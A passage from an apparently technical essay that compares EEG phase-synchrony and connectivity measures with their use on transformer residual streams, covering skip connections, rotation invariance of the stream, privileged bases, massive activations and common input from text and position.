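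The PLI depends only on which channel leads. If $x$ leads at 75% of moments and follows at the rest, the PLI is 0.5. This makes it less sensitive to the size of the lag but unstable when the lag is near zero, because a small disturbance can then reverse which channel leads (Briels, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2020, *Reproducibility of EEG functional connectivity in Alzheimer’s disease*). The wPLI reduces the problem by giving such moments little weight. *An improved index of phase-synchronization for electrophysiological data* (Vinck, Oostenveld and colleagues), which introduced the wPLI, starts from the fact that volume conduction can inflate both coherence and the PLV.

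Some algebra shows why these measures work and where they stop working. For the two sensors above, the average of $A_xA_y\sin\Delta$ equals

$$(a_1b_2 - a_2b_1)\,I$$

where $I$ is the same average for the two sources. If the sources are unrelated, $I$ is zero and no amount of mixing can change that. If they are related with a lag, $I$ isn't zero, and any two sensors that pick up the sources in different proportions inherit part of it.

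Palva and colleagues call these inherited links ghost interactions. In their grid simulation, they coupled two of the 169 sources. The imaginary version of the PLV removed the false links among neighbours, but it still showed many links between sources near one coupled source and sources near the other. All the lag-based measures they examined share this weakness, so they detect that a lagged interaction exists but misplace it.

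The PLI and wPLI don't remove the influence of signal strength either. Briels and colleagues compared people with Alzheimer's disease to people with memory complaints but no measurable impairment, in two cohorts totaling 809 people. Both measures differed between the groups in the theta band in both cohorts, but the difference was no longer significant after they corrected for the share of EEG power in that band.

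García-Prieto and colleagues note that the PLI and wPLI, which discard zero-lag coupling, miss meaningful coupling between some brain areas, and that the plain PLV sometimes separates groups or conditions better. Researchers can hope that most meaningful coupling in the brain has a lag, because most signals there take time to travel.

### Zero lag along the token axis

In a transformer, lag-based measures remove more than the copying done by the skip connection. If token position serves as time, the skip connection copies the stream at token 100 in one layer to token 100 in the next, at zero lag. The MLP also computes its output for token 100 from the stream at token 100, and so does an attention head to the extent that it attends to its own position. Lag-based measures ignore zero-lag coupling, so they discard these computations along with the copying and leave mainly what attention carries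 from earlier positions to later ones.

They capture only part of that. For example, a coordinate might carry a pure wave of 0.1 cycles per token, while a head always attends to the previous token and adds a half-size copy of what the coordinate held there. The copy lags by 36°, so the sum lags the coordinate's earlier state by about 12°, which gives an ImC of about 0.20. If the head attended five tokens back instead, its copy would lag by half a cycle and cancel half the wave without shifting it, so ImC would be 0. If it attended ten tokens back, the copy would lag by a full cycle and ImC would again be 0. The frequency band therefore determines which heads a researcher can detect.

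Many heads attend at varying distances. Induction heads, for instance, attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. As the distance changes from token to token, so does the lag, and contributions in different directions tend to cancel. A lag-based measure could easily miss this kind of copying, which is important to how language models learn from their context.

Ghost interactions also have a counterpart in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 33 stream states, counting the starting vector and the state after each of its 32 layers. Suppose one head in layer 10 adds a lagged copy of a signal that the stream has carried from the start. The 23 states after this write contain the copy and the 10 before it don't, so a researcher who calculated ImC for every pair of states could find 230 lagged links from a single write.

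### Recording the writes themselves

EEG researchers also try to undo the mixing. They build a model of the head, predict how each possible source would appear at the sensors, and work backwards from the recordings to the sources. Hundreds of sensors can't determine the activity of thousands of possible sources without further assumptions, so methods that make different assumptions give different answers. Palva and colleagues warn that some leakage always remains.

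In a transformer, the layers' writes don't have to be estimated. Every write enters the stream with a weight of exactly 1, and anyone with access to the model can record it before the addition or subtract one stream state from the next. This is equivalent to perfect source reconstruction, and comparing writes instead of stream states completely removes the skip-connection effect. In the example of independent writes, neighbouring stream states had a PLV of 0.81, but the writes themselves would have a PLV of about 0.17, which is the chance level for 26 samples. Phase-locking between two layers' writes is therefore much better evidence that the layers work together than phase-locking between stream states.

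Phase-locking between a write A and a later layer's write B doesn't prove that B's block uses A, because its input stream contains all earlier writes. Both blocks might instead use the same earlier write, or A might influence a third block that influences B. Suppose that half the variance of both A and B comes from one earlier write and the rest is independent. Their correlation is 0.5 and their phase-locking value (PLV) is 0.41. If B instead takes a quarter of its variance directly from A, the correlation and PLV don't change.

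Removing A and running the model again can separate these cases, though collecting more data can't. B changes if its block uses A, and stays the same if the two only share a common input. Csordás and colleagues use this approach when they skip layers and measure the size of the change directly, which doesn't require a phase.

Researchers must also choose which writes to compare. An MLP's write is the sum of contributions from thousands of neurons, and an attention block's is the sum of its heads' writes, so the writes of two closely related heads could cancel in the total. Computing a phase also requires reducing each write, a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, to a single signal, such as one of those coordinates.

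### A connectivity map of attention heads

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) carried out a large analysis of this kind on the writes of individual attention heads, using ordinary correlation instead of phases. They recorded the length of each head's write at every token, then correlated the resulting series for every pair of heads. Neuroscientists call a table of such correlations functional connectivity.

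They also calculated structural connectivity from the weights alone. For an earlier head A and a later head B, they multiplied the matrix that determines what A adds to the stream by the matrices that determine how B uses the stream. The size of the product measures how strongly A could influence B. This measure has three parts, for A's effect on B's queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine where B attends, and the values determine what information it copies from there.

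Li and colleagues regard common input as the dominant artefact, since all heads in a layer read from the same stream. Their main measure, partial functional connectivity, therefore removes the part of each series that can be predicted from the length of the stream vector at that token. This correction is modest because it uses one number per token to represent a vector of 768 or 4,096 coordinates. Their symbol for the length also has an index of 0, which suggests that they measured it before any layer had added to the stream. Strong correlations within layers remained after the correction, and Li and colleagues attribute them to the shared stream.

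They first tested whether the method could recover a known feature of Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each group of four heads shares one set of key and value matrices. On about 50,000 tokens of text, the average size of the correlation was 0.360 between heads in the same group and 0.176 between heads in the same layer but different groups. When they shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, this difference averaged zero and varied by 0.0034. An algorithm that sorts heads into communities by their correlations put an average of 79.5% of each group into the same community, compared with 68.5% for shuffled groups.

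The method clearly detects something real, but the correlation of 0.360 is entirely between heads that do not interact. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot influence one another during a pass. Heads in a group also apply the same key and value matrices to the same stream, so they have even more input in common than other heads in their layer. The result shows how much correlation common input can produce, even after a correction meant to reduce it.

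Li and colleagues compared structural and partial functional connectivity for pairs of heads in different layers, where one head can influence the other. The correlation between the two was 0.075 across Llama 3.1 8B, and fell from 0.173 in the first third of the layers to 0.011 in the last. In GPT-2 small it was 0.20 in the middle and late layers. In Pythia-160M, a model of the same shape with different training, it was 0.40 in the early layers and −0.07 in the late ones. Across each of these two models as a whole, it was about zero. So in most parts of these networks, we can infer very little about which heads have strong connections from which heads have correlated activity. One possible reason is that a model rarely uses many of its strong connections. Another is that the correlations come mostly from shared input.

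Li and colleagues' most interesting test compared their communities with a circuit that earlier researchers had found through interventions. Those researchers identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small that help it complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and sorted them into seven classes by function. Li and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 tokens of ordinary text and checked whether heads of the same class landed in the same community. On a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match), the agreement was 0.41 with plain correlations and 0.37 with partial ones. A copy of the model with random weights scored 0.05.

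Comparison with the random copy somewhat overstates the result. When Li and colleagues kept the trained model's communities and shuffled the class labels among the 26 heads, the average agreement was about 0.17. The real values were still significantly higher, with $p$ at most 0.002. However, the classes also differ in depth, since the heads that detect a repeated name are in early layers and those that produce the answer are in the last three. Correlations are strongest within layers, so communities that reflected only depth would also match the classes to some extent. Shuffling labels among heads at similar depths would show how much agreement remains after accounting for depth.

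Li and colleagues compared their data with four null models, each of which lacks some particular structure. They shuffled the class labels, scrambled the timing of each head's activity while keeping its frequencies, rewired the network while keeping each head's number of connections, and exchanged heads within layers before recalculating the structural connections. Scrambling the timing removes every relationship between heads, including common input, so a correlation that exceeds this null could still come entirely from the shared stream, even though it is not due to chance. Li and colleagues accept that their functional measure can't separate direct interaction from shared influences, and propose it as a way to find candidate circuits that others can test by intervention.

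### Coherence as a result of communication

Neuroscientists disagree about how to interpret almost the same calculation. In Fries's account, synchrony between two areas allows them to communicate. In 2021, Marius Schneider, Martin Vinck and colleagues proposed the reverse, that coherence appears because one area's output forms part of the other area's signal. Schneider says in the Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* (2022) that the idea had been around for a few years, but that nobody had written it as an equation and collected evidence for it.

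Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, set out the model. The sender has its own activity $x_1$. The receiver's recorded signal is its own activity plus a delayed copy of the sender's, scaled by a connection strength $w$. The two areas' own activities are independent. If the sender's power is $\alpha$ times the receiver's own power at some frequency, the squared coherence there is

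$$C^2 = \frac{w^2\alpha}{1+w^2\alpha}$$

With $w=1$ and $\alpha=4$, this is 0.8, so the coherence is 0.89. This equals the correlation in the skip-connection example because a write with half the stream's standard deviation has a quarter of its power, and the stream enters the sum with a weight of 1. The model describes a skip connection with a delay. Because of the delay, measures such as ImC and the PLI don't remove the effect in the brain.

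Under the formula, coherence could also change while the connection stays the same. Attention increases gamma coherence between the visual areas V1 and V4, apparently without increasing gamma power, but it also moves V1's rhythm to a slightly higher frequency. Dowdall and colleagues simulated this shift. In a receiver that simply accumulated its input, $\alpha$ rose at the new frequency when the sender's peak moved away from the receiver's, because the receiver had less activity of its own there. Coherence therefore rose, as in the experiments. Coherence fell when the receiver instead amplified inputs near its own preferred frequency.

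They suggest replacing coherence with explained power, which is the squared coherence multiplied by the receiver's total power. This estimates how much of the receiver's signal came from the sender. In the skip-connection example, explained power is $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$, which is exactly the variance of the stream that the layer passed on, so the effect would correctly be attributed to copying.

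Schneider and colleagues' experiments fit the model. Greenwood and Ward note that coherence persisted when the experimenters silenced neurons in the receiving area. They also note that the two areas' electric fields were coherent in the beta band, even though the receiving area's neurons didn't fire in step with the sender's and the area had no significant beta rhythm of its own that could synchronize with the sender's.

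Defenders of communication through coherence have answered with evidence that phase relations predict behaviour. In *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* (2023), Parto-Dezfouli, Vezoli and colleagues, including Fries, recorded from 15 brain areas in two macaques that had to respond when a stimulus changed. The monkeys responded faster when the gamma rhythms of visual areas were close to their usual phase relation in the 200 milliseconds before the change. The same was true of beta rhythms in frontal and central areas.

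The effect appeared only when the relevant stimulus was on the side that the recorded hemisphere processes, so general alertness is an unlikely explanation. Gamma power didn't predict reaction times, so a stronger rhythm alone can't explain the result. The effect of momentary phase is harder to explain if coherence is merely a by-product of transmission.

But the source-mixing model might also explain this. When little of the sender's signal arrives, the receiver's own activity dominates the recording and shifts the measured phase away from its usual value. Weak transmission could then cause both the unusual phase and the slow response. Parto-Dezfouli and colleagues did not manipulate the phase, so their data can't rule this out.

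Some researchers now accept that coherence can both cause communication and result from it. Vinck, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *Principles of large-scale neural interactions*, list coherence through communication as one of four mechanisms, alongside communication through coherence, resonance and non-linear integration. Greenwood and Ward suggest that synchrony might help transmit attended information while coherence elsewhere is a by-product, and they note that Schneider and colleagues did not manipulate attention. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* derives both coherence and successful communication from one circuit, in which V1 and V2 communicate most strongly at the frequencies where their coherence peaks, because both quantities come from the same table of relationships between neurons. Coherence could then be a useful sign of communication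 without causing it.

For a transformer, it makes sense to start with the by-product explanation, because communication through coherence requires a receiver that is alternately easy and hard to excite, and a transformer block applies the same weights at every token. The closest counterpart to changing excitability is normalisation, which gives a write of a given norm less influence on the next block at tokens where the stream's norm is large. If the stream's norm rose and fell regularly along a text, writes would have more effect at some points in the cycle than at others.

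Researchers could test this by adding the same small vector to the stream at different points in the cycle and measuring how much later writes change. They would have to compare similar tokens, because a comma and a verb may respond differently for reasons unrelated to phase.

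## How the choice of coordinates changes the result

The PLV between two coordinates of the residual stream depends on the choice of axes. Each coordinate is one axis of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and anyone with the weights can rewrite the model with different axes without changing its outputs. An EEG sensor differs because it has a place on the head, so a researcher can say which parts of the brain lie near it.

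### Rotating the stream without changing the model

An orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, and multiplying by its transpose $Q^\top$ undoes the change. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that applying such a matrix to a transformer's whole residual stream leaves every output the same if one adjusts the weights to compensate.

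Normalisation needs some preparation first, because parts of it treat each axis separately. Most models multiply every normalised coordinate by a learned gain, and we can move these gains into the input matrix of the next block. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. We can subtract it in advance from every starting vector and every write, so that the stream's mean is always zero. The remaining step only rescales the vector according to its length, which a rotation doesn't change, so $\text{Norm}(Qh) = Q\,\text{Norm}(h)$. The rest takes five steps:

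1. Rotate the starting vector of every token, so that $h$ becomes $Qh$.
2. Replace each block's input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$. Since $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top\,\text{Norm}(Qh) = W_{\text{in}}\,\text{Norm}(h)$, the inside of the block computes exactly what it did before.
3. Replace each block's output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$, and rotate its bias too. The write $m$ becomes $Qm$.
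4. Add the write to the stream as usual. The result is $Qh + Qm = Q(h+m)$, which is the old stream, rotated.
5. Replace the final output matrix $W$ with $WQ^\top$, which gives every possible next token the same probability as before.

*QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that no activation coordinate has extreme values, which makes the activations easier to store as 4-bit numbers.

To see what a rotation does to synchrony, suppose that two coordinates carry independent signals $x_1$ and $x_2$ with variances 9 and 1. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

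$$u = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each new coordinate has a variance of $(9+1)/2 = 5$, and their covariance is $(9-1)/2 = 4$. Their correlation is therefore $4/5 = 0.8$, although the original coordinates were uncorrelated. If the signals are Gaussian, the PLV rises from chance level to about 0.70, by the formula given earlier. The PLV is high because the stronger signal now dominates both coordinates, so both phases mostly follow it. Rotations by smaller angles give every correlation between 0 and 0.8. Filtering doesn't prevent this, because filtering a rotated signal gives the same result as rotating a filtered one.

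Measures that ignore zero lag would stay at zero in this example, but they don't solve the problem in general. *Mathematical Relations Between Measures of Brain Connectivity Estimated From Electrophysiological Recordings* (Nolte, Galindo-Leon and colleagues, 2020) discusses lagged coherence, a relative of imaginary coherency. The size of lagged coherence stays the same however two sources mix, but the paper stresses that this no longer holds with more than two sources. A rotation of the residual stream can mix hundreds of coordinates.

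Rotation doesn't remove the effect of the skip connection either. The skip connection copies the stream along every axis, so a coordinate will resemble itself in the next layer whichever axes we choose. If this copying causes the strong continuity of single coordinates, we should expect that continuity along arbitrary axes too, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts call it unexpected because the axes are arbitrary.

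### Flipping signs

The simplest orthogonal matrices multiply some coordinates by −1 and leave the others alone. Multiplying a wave by −1 swaps its peaks and troughs, which shifts its phase by 180° at every token. The PLV of a pair stays the same, because the phase difference between the two coordinates shifts by the same amount at every token. But if two coordinates carry the same signal, flipping the sign of one reduces their order parameter R from 1 to 0.

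Suppose 128 coordinates all carry the same signal, each with a random sign. Then R is the difference between the number of positive and negative signs, divided by 128. R averages about 0.07 across random choices of sign and doesn't change during the text, so metastability M is 0. For 128 unrelated coordinates with random phases, the average R is about 0.08 and M is about 0.04. Perfect synchrony therefore gives a slightly lower average R than no synchrony. Doubling every phase before averaging would fix this, because the 180° difference between opposite signs would become 360°, but R could still change under other rotations of the coordinates.

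Neuroscientists face this problem in source reconstruction, where they estimate activity inside the brain from sensors outside it. *Spectrally resolved fast transient brain states in electrophysiological data* explains that reversing both the orientation and the polarity of a current source leaves its magnetic field unchanged. The sign of each reconstructed signal is therefore arbitrary and can differ between regions, sessions and people. *Spontaneous cortical activity transiently organises into frequency specific phase-coupling networks* warns that a real connection can cancel out in a group average if some people's signals have flipped signs.

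The usual remedy is to align the signs. *Canonical Hidden Markov Model Networks for studying M/EEG* (Gohil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided the brain into 52 regions, used the person with the most typical pattern of correlations as a template, and searched for the sign flips that made everyone else's pattern match it. This works because everyone has the same 52 regions. But if two language models start training from different random weights, coordinate 300 in one has no counterpart in the other, so flipping signs can't align them.

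### A shared signal that the model ignores

EEG has another arbitrary choice, the reference. Equipment can only measure differences in electric potential, so every channel is the potential at one sensor minus the potential at a reference, such as an earlobe or the average of all sensors. If the reference fluctuates as strongly as the sensors do, the channels of two unrelated sensors will have a correlation of 0.5 and a PLV of about 0.41, because both contain the same subtracted signal.

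Ríos-Herrera, Olguín-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of EEG References on the Analysis of Spatio-Temporal Interrelation Patterns*, tested seven references on simulated recordings with known correlations. The average and the median of all sensors usually worked best, but both could seriously distort the pattern when most sensors were correlated. The researchers recommend analysing the same data with several references. *The dominance of large-scale phase dynamics in human cortex* is a good example of such a check. Averaging over sensors artificially raises global synchrony, so its researchers repeated part of their analysis with up to eight times the usual weight on the average reference, and their conclusions held.

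GPT-2 has an equivalent of the reference because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before every block and before the final output. A signal that is the same in all coordinates therefore does not affect the model's output. Suppose we added a wave of 0.1 cycles per token to the position embeddings, with the same value in all 1,024 coordinates of GPT-2-medium. The skip connections would carry the wave through every layer, and LayerNorm would remove it from each block's input. The model would produce the same text, but with a large enough wave, every PLV and R would be close to 1 in the band that Ugail and Howard studied.

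### Trained models do have some special axes

The architecture allows any choice of axes, but training produces models in which some coordinates stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a token's vector would follow a bell curve and have a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 for the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

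They then searched for the cause. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike didn't remove the extreme values, and rotating that model after training had almost no effect on its loss. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models learned just as well as the original, but their stream had a kurtosis of about 3, so the model didn't need special axes in the stream to perform well. By elimination, they suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so depends on the axes.

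Later experiments supported this. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis of its activations rose to more than 100 above 3, the value for a normal distribution. With stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't depend on the axes, it stayed near 3, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) changed Adam to collect its statistics along rotated axes, and the extreme activations almost disappeared.

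Adam is only part of the explanation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use extreme activations to rescale the others during normalisation. Giving models another way to do this made the extreme activations much smaller, even with Adam.

Some coordinates also have a clear function. The largest values, called massive activations, can be thousands of times the median, and they occur in the same few coordinates whatever the text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) identifies coordinates 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2, and finds that fixing the three largest at zero or at their median raises the loss. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early MLP blocks create these values, the skip connection preserves them, and many attention heads then attend heavily to the tokens that carry them.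 *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces their appearance to a single input coordinate of such a block, which is always the same in a given model.

### Do special axes rescue coordinate-wise synchrony?

These findings justify studying a few coordinates individually, but they don't show that an ordinary coordinate is a meaningful unit. In Elhage and colleagues' model, 2 to 5% of the coordinates in each layer had extreme values, so a random sample of 32 coordinates would contain about one of them.

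The massive coordinates are also poor candidates for oscillators. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes them as nearly constant biases at only a few tokens, usually the first token or a delimiter. A band-pass filter turns an isolated spike into a short burst of waves. Two coordinates that spike at the same token would therefore have equal or opposite phases around it, and their PLV would mainly reflect that token's position.

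Even if Adam made every axis meaningful, the sign of each coordinate would remain arbitrary. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If we flipped a coordinate's sign before training a model with RMSNorm, the gradients of its weights would change sign but their squares would stay the same. Training would produce the same model with that coordinate flipped, so R would still depend on the random starting weights.

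Special coordinates also make synchrony more sensitive to rotation. Suppose one of 1,280 independent coordinates has a standard deviation 20 times that of the others. Every pair has a correlation of 0 along the original axes, but about 0.24 or −0.24 after a rotation that spreads the strong signal evenly over all coordinates. A model rotated this way for 4-bit storage could have a very different synchrony pattern from the original while giving the same answers.

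The original axes may still be useful in practice. They don't change after training, so a coordinate-wise R is reproducible for a given model and might predict something about that model's behaviour. If it did, we would have to treat it as an arbitrary statistic that happens to work rather than a measurement of how synchronised the model is, and we would have no reason to expect the same threshold to work in another model. Repeating the analysis along random axes would show whether the original ones matter.

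### Measures that don't depend on the axes

Several measures avoid the problem. In models with LayerNorm, researchers should first subtract the mean of each token's coordinates, as the model does.

The cosine similarity of two whole vectors depends only on the angle between them, which rotation leaves unchanged. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated it for successive states of the stream and found that it rose with depth. But a high cosine can be misleading, because *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that the vectors of randomly chosen tokens tend to point in similar directions. A massive activation makes this problem much worse. If two otherwise unrelated vectors with 4,096 coordinates have the same value in one coordinate, and that value is 1,000 times the typical size, their cosine is about 0.996.

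Phase can survive rotation too, if we combine all coordinates before calculating it. Let $z_i(t)$ and $w_i(t)$ be the analytic signals of coordinate $i$ in the writes of two layers. The sum

$$c(t) = \sum_i z_i(t)\,\overline{w_i(t)}$$

where the bar reverses the sign of the phase, doesn't change when the same rotation applies to both layers. Its angle is an overall phase difference between the writes, and averaging the corresponding unit arrows over tokens gives a PLV that doesn't depend on the axes. Strong coordinates count for more in this sum, so massive activations could still dominate it.

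Canonical correlation is more flexible. It finds the pair of directions, one in each layer, along which activity is most strongly correlated, and then looks for further pairs. Rotating each layer's coordinates separately doesn't change the result, so the method can also compare two different models. *Identifying good practices for detecting inter-regional linear functional connectivity from EEG* describes how neuroscientists use a similar search to find lagged connections between brain regions with many signals each. The drawback is overfitting. With 768 coordinates per layer and 256 tokens, canonical correlation will find a perfect match in pure noise. Even with ten coordinates per layer, noise would give a correlation above 0.9 if only 26 samples were independent.

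Other measures use directions that are meaningful in themselves. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few learned features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. This gave up to 34 million features, many of them interpretable. If the stream rotates, a feature's direction rotates with it, so the feature's strength at each token stays the same. Its sign is also fixed, because the strength is always zero or positive. However, most features are absent at most tokens, so counting how often two of them occur together makes more sense than filtering them into waves.

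MLP neurons, which An and colleagues used to study phrases and sentences, also have fixed axes because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Their signs are fixed in GPT-2 but not in Llama, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. Flipping the sign of one of these numbers and of the neuron's output weights leaves the model's output unchanged.

Attention heads are best treated as whole units. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows that rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves its attention weights unchanged, so single coordinates inside a head can be as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. The attention weights and the length of the vector the head adds to the residual stream stay the same when the coordinates are rotated. Li and colleagues used this length in their connectivity map, so their correlations would be the same in a rotated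 copy of the model.

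## Common input from text and position

Even a synchrony measure that doesn't depend on the axes can be high for two channels that don't affect each other, because the same outside signal may drive both. Neuroscientists call this common input. For example, two strangers in a cinema have similar activity in their visual areas because they are watching the same film. Common input is normal in a transformer, since every channel responds to the same text.

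Common input can produce high synchrony on its own. In one simulation run, Greenwood and Ward set the connection between the visual areas V1 and V2 to zero and drove both strongly with the same alpha rhythm. Phase coherence between the areas was high, although no information passed directly from one to the other.

Measures that ignore zero lag guard against common input only if it reaches both channels at once. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* simulates two unconnected sources that receive input from a third. Imaginary coherency was close to zero when the input reached both sources simultaneously, but almost as high as ordinary coherence when it reached one a step later than the other. With this delay, Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal, wrongly showed the source that received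 the input earlier influencing the other. The only remedy in this example was to record the third source and remove its contribution.

### How neuroscientists handle a shared stimulus

The problem is especially clear in hyperscanning, which records the brain activity of two or more people at once. Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, compares brains to pendulum clocks. Two clocks can stay in sync because they influence each other, one drives the other, something outside drives both, or they happen to run at the same speed.

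Burgess recorded ten adults separately as they looked at photographs of faces, then analysed them as 45 pairs. Although the people in these pairs couldn't have interacted, the PLV between their brains increased after a face appeared, for a very large number of electrode pairs. The faces had changed the regularity of everyone's rhythms in a similar way, and regular rhythms have higher PLVs. Burgess points out that a stricter significance test wouldn't help, because the similarity between the recordings was real.

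Short recordings make this worse. Over one second, a 10 Hz rhythm and an unrelated 10.3 Hz rhythm drift apart by only 0.3 of a cycle, which gives a PLV of 0.86. Burgess recommends the circular correlation coefficient, which measures whether two channels run ahead of or behind their expected phases at the same moments. In simulations without a lag, the true strength of coupling explained 99% of the variation in this coefficient but only 16% of the variation in the PLV. *Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies* (Zimmermann, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more reliable way to calculate it. The coefficient would be useful for transformers, because a band-pass filter gives every channel roughly the same frequency. But it can't remove common input, because a shared stimulus can push both channels ahead at the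 same moment.

A standard remedy for common input is to present a stimulus many times, average the responses, and subtract this average (the evoked response) from each trial. Any synchrony in the remainder is less likely to come from the stimulus. The subtraction can change the result. In *Frontal Theta Oscillations in Perceptual Decision-Making Reflect Cognitive Control and Confidence*, clear stimuli produced stronger lagged coupling than noisy ones in the evoked response, but slightly weaker coupling in the remainder.

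Subtracting the average response can leave part of the response in the remainder. If two neurons respond more strongly on the same trials, the subtraction leaves an excess in both on those trials and a deficit in both on the weaker ones. *Robust point-process Granger causality analysis in presence of exogenous temporal modulations* shows that this can make two independent simulated neurons appear causally linked. *Collinear Stimuli Induce Local and Cross-Areal Coherence in the Visual Cortex* notes that subtraction may also remove real interaction if that interaction always follows the stimulus at the same delay.

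For pairs of people, researchers can instead compare real partners with artificial pairs. *Interbrain coupling during language learning contributes to learning outcomes* paired teachers and learners from different sessions of the same task and used their coupling as a baseline. *Analytical pipeline optimisation in developmental fNIRS hyperscanning data* describes two other controls, in which people do the task alone or watch a video together without interacting. However, real partners in a conversation hear the same words at the same time and artificial pairs do not, so a difference in coupling could still come from the words. Zada et al. (2025), in *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*, argue that measuring the linguistic content two speakers share requires an explicit model of that content.

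Shared input can be useful. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that uses one person's brain activity to find the responses that others share. The correlation can be a good measure of shared responses even if it is a poor measure of interaction.

### A transformer has no activity apart from its response

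Subtracting the evoked response, which is the average response to a repeated stimulus, works for brains because a brain responds a little differently each time. A transformer always responds identically to the same text, so the average over repeated runs equals each single run, and subtracting it leaves exactly zero. Random sampling during generation doesn't change this, because it affects later activations only through the tokens it selects.

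Two layers may interact strongly even when the text fully determines both, so we can't remove all common input and then look for synchrony in what is left. We can remove particular features of the text, such as its punctuation, but we still need an intervention to find out whether one layer affects another.

Line breaks are a simple example of a driver. Suppose a text is a list with a line break every ten tokens, and two unconnected channels respond to the breaks, one immediately and the other after a delay of two tokens. A filter that keeps 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token turns both channels into waves with a period of ten tokens. Their phase difference is always 72°, so their PLV is 1 and the magnitude of their imaginary coherency is 0.95. Poems, tables and code can have regular line breaks. Commas and full stops are less regular, but two channels that respond to the same commas will still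 have related phases.

Repeated words have a similar effect, because a given token always adds the same embedding to the residual stream. If a model gets stuck repeating a ten-token phrase, the activity in many channels will also repeat every ten tokens. Differences in the generated text could therefore explain differences in synchrony between conditions, including those in Ugail and Howard's experiment with GPT-2-medium.

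The first token is a driver in almost any text because of the massive activations described earlier. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found that the norm of the activations spikes at the first position in both GPT-2 and LLaMA. In LLaMA, the spike occurs even when the first token isn't the special token that normally begins a text. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces part of the first position's special role in GPT-2 to its position vector, which aligns with a fixed part of many heads' queries and so attracts attention regardless of the text. Researchers should drop this token before filtering.

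### Position as a driver

GPT-2 learns its position vectors during training, and Ning and colleagues show that they form a helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward. Individual coordinates along such a curve contain slow waves that are the same in every text. Two coordinates whose waves have the same frequency would have a constant phase difference even if the text were random.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how much of this signal survives in later layers. They ran thousands of texts through several models and split the stream $h_{c,t}$ for text $c$ at position $t$ into four parts:

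$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average deviation at position $t$ across texts, $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average deviation of text $c$ across positions, and the last term is the remainder. The size of the position part is divided by that of the whole stream after subtracting $\mu$, with each measured along its own strongest direction. This ratio averaged 0.84 over GPT-2's layers on a collection of web pages, but only 0.14 in Llama 2.

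Recording what each layer writes to the residual stream, instead of the stream's state, would not remove the position signal. Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's vectors before and after the first layer are almost at right angles, and that the norm of the vectors grows more than a hundredfold through the network. They conclude that skip connections alone can't explain why the position pattern persists. The layers' writes must therefore also contain position signals.

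The band-pass filter probably removes most of the position pattern, though. Song and Zhong calculated the pattern's frequencies in GPT-2, and the ten lowest contained more than 99% of it. Even in a text of 128 tokens, these ten are all below 0.04 cycles per token, while Ugail and Howard's main band starts at 0.05. Their alternative band starts at 0.03, so position could matter more there. Subtracting $\text{pos}_t$ from every text before filtering would remove the average effect of position but, like subtracting an evoked response, would leave any effect that varies with the text.

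Llama models use rotary position embeddings, which don't add a position vector to the stream. Inside each attention head, they split the query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation at position $m$, the score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

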